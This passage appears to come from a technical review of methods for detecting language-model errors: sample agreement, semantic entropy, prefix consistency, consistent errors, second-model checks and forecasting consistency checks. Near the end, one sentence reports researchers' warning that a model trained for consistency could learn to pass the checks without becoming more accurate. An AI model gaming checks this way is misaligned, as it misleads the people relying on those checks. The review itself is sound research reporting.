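Farquhar and colleagues trained their probe on only 400 questions from each set, while most of the reliability heads described earlier were trained on thousands of examples. Their result therefore doesn't show that sampling beats a well-trained head. Their finding that counting samples worked about as well as adding up probabilities is more useful for developers, since probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

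The method is designed to detect confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Because these results differ, developers should test a few settings on their own model.

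### An audit of a deployed model

In their audit of Apple's on-device model, Pandey and colleagues compared agreement among five sampled answers to each question with signals that need only one answer. One of these signals was the ratio of hedging phrases to checking phrases in the model's reasoning. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions and school maths.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
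| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging-to-checking ratio | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Response length | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement of five samples, same labels | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Agreement of five samples, own labels | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The two rows for agreement differ in what counts as correct. The "own labels" record whether the most common of the five answers was right, while the labels for all the other rows record whether the model's free-form answer was right. In the fair comparison, where every signal uses the same labels, agreement beats the best single-answer signal by 0.19 on trivia and 0.11 on maths, and both gaps were statistically significant. The maths gap is smaller because long responses to maths problems were more often wrong, so length already helped predict errors.

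The correlation between agreement and correctness also depends on how correctness is labeled. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested a small model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.21 with whether the majority answer was right, but only 0.12 with the alternative measure of accuracy, and the lower figure may not differ from zero. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, agreement always correlated positively with the majority answer's correctness, but never above 0.6.

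Pandey and colleagues also asked Apple's model 76 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. Without the check, the model confidently made up answers to 75.0% of the questions. Withholding answers when the samples disagreed reduced this to 2.6%. But the system also withheld answers to most ordinary factual questions, so part of the improvement may come from a very strict threshold.

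Apple's model is small, and agreement may be less useful for models whose answers vary less. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), five models chose which software function to call and what arguments to give it. The more often a model's samples were unanimous, the closer the AUROC of agreement came to 0.5 (r = −0.96). On one set of tasks, all five samples matched for about 95% of the problems. Agreement gives all those problems the same score, so it can't rank them. A score based on another model's log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on the same problems. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer should check how often a model's samples differ before paying for more of them.

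### Prefix consistency

Current reasoning models still give varying answers to hard maths and science problems, and each answer can take thousands of tokens. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found that regenerating only the end of an answer can provide useful information. They cut each chain of reasoning after 75% of its tokens, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same final answer.

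Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five open-weight models and four benchmarks. The rates ranged from 45.0% to 95.5% for right answers and from 14.0% to 61.7% for wrong ones. The table shows the rates for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, and AIME 2025, a maths competition.

| Model | Science, right | Science, wrong | AIME, right | AIME, wrong |
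|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| Nemotron3 30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 74.7% | 38.2% |
| Nemotron2 9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Ministral3 14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 77.3% | 26.1% |

These rates give a rough estimate of how informative one regeneration is. Suppose an answer from gpt-oss-120B to a science problem has a 50% chance of being right. If the new ending leads to the same answer, the chance rises to 0.660 / (0.660 + 0.223) ≈ 75%. If it leads to a different answer, the chance falls to 0.340 / (0.340 + 0.777) ≈ 30%.

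With a single regeneration, the check has only two outcomes, so its AUROC depends only on the two rates:

AUROC = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2,

where r_C is the rate at which right answers return and r_W is the rate for wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120B on science problems this is 0.72, while for Nemotron2 9B it is only 0.54. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, ahead of scores based on token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True).

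These AUROCs come from comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem, so they are not comparable with the 0.75 and 0.79 for Apple's model, which are also raised by differences between questions. Iwase and colleagues left ordinary agreement between full samples out of this comparison. They tested it separately by giving answers that came back more weight in a majority vote.

The weighting can rescue a right answer that would lose an ordinary vote. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p, the right answer returns in a share p·r_C of all attempts and the wrong one in a share (1 − p)·r_W. When a new ending changes the answer, both answers get the same small weight and cancel out. With many samples, the right answer therefore wins if

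p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

At the rates for gpt-oss-120B on science problems, p needs to be only about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote. This is only an illustration, because real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between problems.

In the experiments, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to achieve 99% of the accuracy gain from ordinary voting, and the largest saving was a factor of 21. The 99% threshold favours the weighted vote because ordinary voting improves very slowly near its limit. For gpt-oss-120B on science problems, ordinary voting took 2.5 million tokens per problem to reach 99% of the gain, and the weighted vote took about a twentieth of that. Ordinary voting took only 45,000 tokens to reach 75% of the gain, and the weighted vote saved about a third of them. The weighted vote had little or no advantage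 for Nemotron3 30B on two maths sets, where single answers were already nearly as accurate as the vote.

The system sometimes reaches the same wrong answer again because the mistake is in the part it kept, and the new ending builds on it. Wrong answers came back more often in maths than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest that maths errors may be miscalculations that the rest of the reasoning follows consistently, but they haven't tested this. Cutting earlier would leave fewer mistakes in place but require more new text.

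### False alarms

Answers can vary without being wrong. If a user asks for a city in Australia, ten samples might name ten different cities. The semantic entropy would be 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, although every answer is right. Ambiguous wording has a similar effect. When asked for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer "Tbilisi" in half the samples and "Atlanta" in the other half, because Georgia is both a country and an American state. The entropy is then 0.69, although each answer is correct under one reading of the question.

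Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not separate this kind of uncertainty from a lack of information. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the possible outputs and does not come from missing knowledge. A system can avoid some of these false alarms by asking users which meaning they intended or by skipping the check for open-ended requests. Most of these experiments use questions with one short reference answer, so the published AUROCs probably understate the problem in ordinary use.

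Other false alarms come from mistakes in grouping the answers. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Small error rates in grouping answers by meaning can add up. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA answers and 95.5% accurate on CoQA answers. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and the system compares the other nine with the first. If each comparison has an independent 92.7% chance of being right, there is a 49% chance of at least one mistake. A mistake that splits off one answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. The real risk is probably lower, since many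 sampled answers have identical wording and are easy to match.

The choice of judge also varies between studies:

- Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to recognise entailment.
- Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.
- *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, uses RoBERTa because DeBERTa was incompatible with its software.
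- *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose vector representations have a similarity above 0.75, using an embedding model that works across languages.

These methods could group the same answers differently, so two figures for "semantic entropy" may not measure quite the same thing. A similarity threshold could also group "The capital is Sydney" with "The capital is Canberra", because they differ by only one word, and so miss errors.

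Code is particularly hard to group, because two correct programs can look completely different. In *Proxy Confidence*, agreement based on the text of the programs had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.64 on three sets of programming problems. Grouping programs by how they behaved on the problems' public tests raised the AUROC to between 0.72 and 0.84 on two of the sets. However, running tests provides outside evidence of correctness, so the higher figures don't come from self-consistency alone.

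### The cost of sampling

Drawing five samples means generating about five times as much text as drawing one. Pandey and colleagues point out that this uses battery power on a phone, although a device can generate the samples in parallel, so users need not wait five times as long. A system can limit the check to questions where an error would be serious.

The first few samples bring most of the benefit. If a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, the share of samples giving that answer has a standard error of 0.22 with five samples and 0.11 with twenty, so halving the error requires four times as many samples. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 samples instead of 40, and Pandey and colleagues found that five samples gave most of the gain. SelfCheckGPT's passage scores had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

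Voting also improves accuracy little when a model is already accurate. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the average accuracy of three reasoning models on a set of maths problems rose from 93.5% with one answer to 94.0% with five, and stayed at 94.0% with eight.

Comparing the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but semantic entropy compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and the entailment model is much smaller than the model that wrote the answers. SelfCheckGPT takes more computation, because its test passages averaged eight sentences and the most accurate version made about 160 calls to a language model per passage, in addition to writing 20 further passages. Manakul and colleagues suggest using an entailment model as the judge to reduce the computation. It scored 92.5 for finding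 false sentences, compared with 93.4 for the language model.

Another way to use fewer tokens is to stop sampling once the early answers agree. Iwase and colleagues tested one such rule, Adaptive Consistency. For Nemotron3 30B on AIME 2025, it reached 99% of the gain from voting with about a fifth of the tokens, and did much better than prefix consistency. On harder problems, where the samples kept disagreeing, prefix consistency usually saved more tokens. Regenerating the last quarter of an answer adds about 25% to the tokens used to write it, if the new ending is as long as the old one, while another full sample doubles them.

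*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for estimating semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes heads trained to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

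## What if the model repeats the same wrong answer?

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.9 whenever someone asks for the capital of Australia. A self-consistency check that draws five samples would find all five agreeing on this wrong answer about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and at least three agreeing on it about 99% of the time.

Taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. If the model answers "Sydney" 90% of the time, that answer fails to win a majority about once in 117 trials with five samples, and about once in 30,000 with fifteen. The measured agreement also tends to settle closer to 0.9, the same score a right answer would get if the model gave it equally often.

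### Where consistent errors come from

A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all samples. One likely source is common misconceptions in the training data, which a model learns to repeat because it is trained to predict text. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) name this as a possible cause, along with biases from later training, but did not test either.

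The evidence is better for errors caused by strong associations. Text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, so a model may answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born, although the answer is Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models completed 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as based on an association with that person. Otherwise they counted it as unassociated, meaning the model had more or less invented the answer.

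Associations accounted for 16% of the errors made by the larger model, Llama 3 8B. The share was about 29% for the best-known people, measured by Wikipedia page views, and about 1% for the least known. Users probably ask more often about well-known people, so these errors may be more common in ordinary use than in the test.

Some inputs trigger the same error repeatedly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43 in one maths problem. In another problem, gpt-oss-20B repeatedly got a simple multiplication wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

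### How common they are

Tan and colleagues counted an error as consistent only if all 15 sampled answers meant the same thing as the model's most likely answer. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This definition is strict. A model that gives a wrong answer 90% of the time produces it in all 15 samples in only 21% of trials, so most such errors would count as inconsistent. A check with five samples would also miss many of these errors.

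If consistent errors persist while others disappear, agreement becomes a worse detector as models improve. On average, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones in the tests by Tan's group. For a mixture in which a share c of the errors is consistent, the AUROC is

AUROC = 0.88(1 − c) + 0.46c.

Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them consistent. The AUROC is then 0.80. If a larger model makes 50 errors but 20 are still consistent, the AUROC falls to 0.71, even though the check works as before.

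Consistent errors can make up most of a model's errors on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports results for gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the model's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. About seven in ten of all its wrong majority answers had this level of agreement. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate, and its samples agreed less often.

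The data came from students' coursework, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. A smaller repeat with recorded versions again found that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than the mini model, this time with both models equally accurate. GPQA is also multiple-choice, and shuffling the options showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in six out of six attempts. They then put extra text before each question, such as a request for help in the voice of a child working on a school project. The model then answered some of the questions wrong. For 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty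 was above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Any imperfect measure leaves some errors above its cutoff, so the range alone doesn't show that these errors are special. Their recurrence is stronger evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the high-certainty errors under two different introductory texts overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. However, the second text presents the answers as those of a student who only needs to pass a test, which may have led the model to imitate a weak student.

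Using a larger model didn't remove the problem here either. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as Gemma 2 9B, and sometimes slightly more certain. These results exclude errors caused by false beliefs, because Simhi and colleagues only used questions that the model could answer.

### Do hidden states give these errors away?

Yax and colleagues found that on new topics, reliability heads mostly follow the model's consistency, which suggests that they would miss consistent errors there. Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on the two kinds of error they had identified. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

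| Signal | Errors from associations | Invented answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected invented answers well and errors from associations poorly. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether what it recalls is true. After fine-tuning on examples of one kind of error, the model refused to answer in 82% of new cases when the errors were inventions, but in only 33% when they came from associations.

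This result is partly due to how the errors were sorted. An error counted as an association only if the model relied on the person's name more than it did for the average correct answer. These errors therefore resemble correct answers in their reliance on the name, so a probe on attention to the name was bound to do poorly. The last-token probe is a fairer test, and it still did much worse on these errors.

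Tan and colleagues got better results with probes. They trained and tested one set of probes on consistent errors and another on inconsistent errors, using equal numbers of examples. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model, P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
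| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The low figure for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. When all samples agree, the entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so a correct answer can have the same entropy as a consistent error but never a lower one. A probe trained on consistent errors, however, can detect many of them, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 for each model on familiar questions.

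The two studies' results may differ because they used different questions. The trivia and science questions cover many subjects, so a probe could score well by recognizing topics on which the model often repeats wrong answers. Cheang's group used only four kinds of fact about people, which leaves less room for this shortcut. Neither study compared right and wrong answers to the same question, and no study could do so when the model always gives the same wrong answer.

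A head trained on ordinary graded answers may also do worse than these probes, because its training data contains consistent errors only in proportion to how often they occur. Developers who want to catch these errors should sample several answers to each training question, find the errors that recur, and report the head's AUROC on those separately.

### What training does to confidence

After learning to predict text, most models are trained further to make their answers more useful. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that the method used for this further training affects whether a model's probabilities still reliably indicate if its answers are correct.

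Supervised fine-tuning on example answers minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as a reliability head. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in some group, and the right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A with probability q, its average loss is

−[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)],

which is lowest at q = 0.6. The model's probability then matches how often A is right.

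Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for right answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best strategy is always to answer A, and the model is then wrong 40% of the time with complete confidence. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, has a similar effect. Its loss depends on how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so widening the gap keeps lowering the loss.

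To test the argument, Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data with each method. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, they had the model judge its own answer and used the probability of "yes". The table averages the results over seven sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
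|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved the model's confidence estimates. Xie and colleagues say that DPO and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, made them worse, but the only support for this is a fall in AUROC after DPO. Calibration error fell with both methods, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so another round may have had little left to damage. The training data also included examples of the model judging its own answers, so supervised fine-tuning was partly training a reliability head.

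In theory, the same argument applies to agreement between samples. Two samples match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.52 when q is 0.6 and 1 when q is 1. A model trained fully for reward would therefore always repeat its answer to each of these questions, including the 40% it gets wrong.

Agreement across repeated attempts can still help detect errors when other measures of confidence fail. A model that reasons before answering may be almost certain of its answer by the end of each attempt, yet reach different answers in different attempts. With Apple's on-device model, for example, agreement predicted errors but stated confidence did not.

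The evidence on whether training makes a model repeat wrong answers is indirect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition maths, but confidence does not measure agreement between answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that GRPO made a Qwen2.5 model's solutions more alike on six maths sets, but it compared only correct solutions.

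Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the agreement between wrong answers directly. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so Althoubi could compare the two modes without changing the model's weights. The models answered each problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

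C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1).

For example, if four of six wrong answers give one value and the other two both give another, C is (12 + 2)/30 ≈ 0.47. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Question set | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In all five tests of Qwen3-32B, wrong answers also matched each other more often with reasoning on. The model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the averages for the two modes come from different problems. But the pattern held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems with repeated errors in both modes.

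Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the models were right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled for majority voting, which achieved a quarter of the possible accuracy gain on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. With reasoning, a system that uses agreement to flag errors would have fewer errors to catch, but it would probably miss a larger share of them. These results show the effect of using reasoning, not of the training method. A direct test of the training method would train copies of one model with each method and compare how often their wrong answers match.

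### Asking a second model

A model's review of its own answer is a weak safeguard, as the P(True) scores above show. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which apply concepts more consistently tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes. A second model can catch a consistent error if it doesn't make the same error.

Suppose model A gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the system flags every question on which model B gives a different answer. If B gets 100 of those 200 right, gives a different wrong answer on 40, and repeats A's answer on 60, the system catches 140 errors and misses 60. If B is wrong on 80 of the 800 questions that A gets right, the system also flags those 80 correct answers, so 64% of its flags are on wrong answers.

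How often two models give the same wrong answer therefore matters a great deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

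Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the errors that accurate models share. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, they count as sharing an error. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* also found in an exploratory test that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If half the events happen and two forecasters give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.86.

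Tan and colleagues found less overlap than Kim's group. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. That percentage is out of all those questions, including ones Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can therefore catch many consistent errors even if the two often give the same answer when both are wrong.

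The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. Tan and colleagues had it read the question and the first model's answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 on familiar questions and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other question set. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that needs no graded examples. It measures the probability the second model assigns to the tokens of the first model's answer, and flags the answer if that probability is too low.

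Much of the gain seems to come from the second model's greater knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe detected its consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family, while adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe zero weight. A developer who can run the larger model on every question should compare this check with letting the larger model answer, although the check takes less computation because the larger model only has to read an answer, not write one.

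Shared errors also affect the labels used to train and test reliability heads. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

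## What does a self-compatibility check add?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.5 that it will not. The two numbers should sum to 1 but sum to 1.1, so at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. We can detect this error without knowing the true probability or waiting for the outcome. If the model gives the same two numbers every time, a self-consistency check would find nothing wrong.

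If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.1, the answers pass the test of summing to 1, but they may both be badly wrong. If p is the statement's true probability, the answers are p + e₁ and (1 − p) + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the model's errors, so their sum differs from 1 by e₁ + e₂. If p is 0.2, the errors are 0.7 and −0.7, which cancel. A self-compatibility check can detect errors only when they make the answers inconsistent, so a model that bases both answers on the same false belief will usually pass.

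### Checks without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A tester starts with a rule that links the right answers for several inputs, then looks for inputs where the model's answers break it. For example, no team can win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament should have given it at least a 50% chance of surviving its group. If the model gave less, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, though the tester can't tell which from the rule alone.

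The first test of the method was on chess engines, which play so well that people can't judge their evaluations directly. Leela Chess Zero scores a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect the game, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended.

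Large failures are rare in a strong model, so random testing finds them inefficiently. When Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm that favoured inconsistent positions, the share of positions with a difference above 0.5 rose from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%, depending on the run.

Fluri and colleagues also tested the forecasts of two early OpenAI models against four rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, and two wordings of one question must get the same answer. Forecasts of a quantity that can move in only one direction must follow that direction. For example, the men's 100-metre record can't get slower over time. Forecasts must also obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B)P(B) = P(B | A)P(A). They took the median of several runs for each question and called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how often strong violations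 occurred.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The figures for Bayes' rule look worse partly because they use a different scale. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the rule, so a difference of 0.04 reached the threshold, while a negation pair had to be off by 0.2.

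Random variation explains little of the disagreement between wordings. Asking exactly the same question four times showed that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. A self-consistency check would have missed most of these conflicts, because the model's answer was fairly stable for each wording but differed between wordings.

Reducing one kind of inconsistency did not reduce another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

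### Measuring inconsistency as a sure profit

A model's probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the distance from 1 is a crude measure of inconsistency. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 sum to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. The second pair is a more serious conflict, because a 0.01 chance that the event won't happen means odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, while a 0.89 chance that it will happen means odds of only about 8 to 1.

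Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead measure how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the forecasts. They treat each forecast as a price. A trader who moves the price of an event from q to r earns log r − log q if the event happens, and log(1 − r) − log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Against prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader does best by moving them to about 0.551 and 0.449, which earns about 0.010 whatever happens. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

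V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This value is zero if a and b sum to 1. It is about 0.010 for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. The same calculation works for other logical rules, so violations of different rules are measured in the same unit.

Paleka and colleagues tested language models from 2024 against ten rules, using 200 sets of related questions per rule from prediction markets and 300 from news articles. A model failed a set if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, roughly the profit from forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule on 58% of the market sets and 52% of the news sets.

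All the events had already been decided, so each model's violations could also be compared with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for each rule. A positive number means that less consistent models were also less accurate. The last column is a separate calculation of whether a forecaster could satisfy the rule by answering 0.5 to everything.

| Rule | Market questions | News questions | Does 0.5 always pass? |
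|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Two wordings of P match | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "P and Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "P or Q" lies within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| P equals its average over Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
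| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 satisfies seven of the rules. Those seven have an average correlation of 0.41 on market questions and 0.03 on news questions, while the other three average 0.63 and 0.70. This comparison groups the rules after the fact and covers few models, but the difference makes sense. A forecaster can satisfy the negation rule by staying near 0.5 whenever it is unsure. That doesn't work for the rule about "P and Q", because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25, so the forecaster has to judge how the two events are related.

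Better models tend to do better at everything, which explains part of these correlations. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam collection, and found correlations of 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news. The combined consistency measure was only slightly more informative than the MMLU error rates. The correlations also compare whole models, so they can help a user choose a forecaster, but they don't show that a model's forecasts are less accurate when they fail a check.

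Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, asks GPT-4o mini about each, and replaces the answers with the trader's prices. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. We would expect this from the negation example, where moving 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.551 and 0.449 removes the conflict without adding any information about the event. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate.

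### Faller's test for causal discovery

In causal discovery, an algorithm takes a table of measurements and outputs a causal graph, where an arrow X → Y means that X directly affects Y. Confirming an arrow usually takes an experiment, which may be expensive, unethical or impossible. Researchers therefore mostly test these algorithms on simulated data, which may be generated under the same assumptions that the algorithms make.

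Faller and colleagues proposed a test that works on real data where the true causes are unknown. They run the algorithm on several overlapping sets of variables and check whether one joint causal model could account for all the outputs.

Graphs over different variables can look different and still agree. If income affects diet and diet affects health, a correct graph that leaves out diet has an arrow straight from income to health. If a left-out variable affects both X and Y, a double-headed arrow joins them. A set of graphs is graphically compatible if a single larger graph yields each of them when variables are left out in this way.

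Graphs are interventionally compatible if one joint causal model fits the data and matches every value of p(y | do(x)) that the graphs imply. Here p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone sets X to x, while p(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X happens to equal x. For instance, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but handing out lighters wouldn't cause cancer. Neither kind of compatibility guarantees the other.

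The main example has four variables, which could stand for fertiliser use (X), crop yield (Y), rainfall (Z₁) and the price of fertiliser (Z₂). The algorithm is PC, a standard method that infers the arrows between variables by testing which ones are statistically independent.

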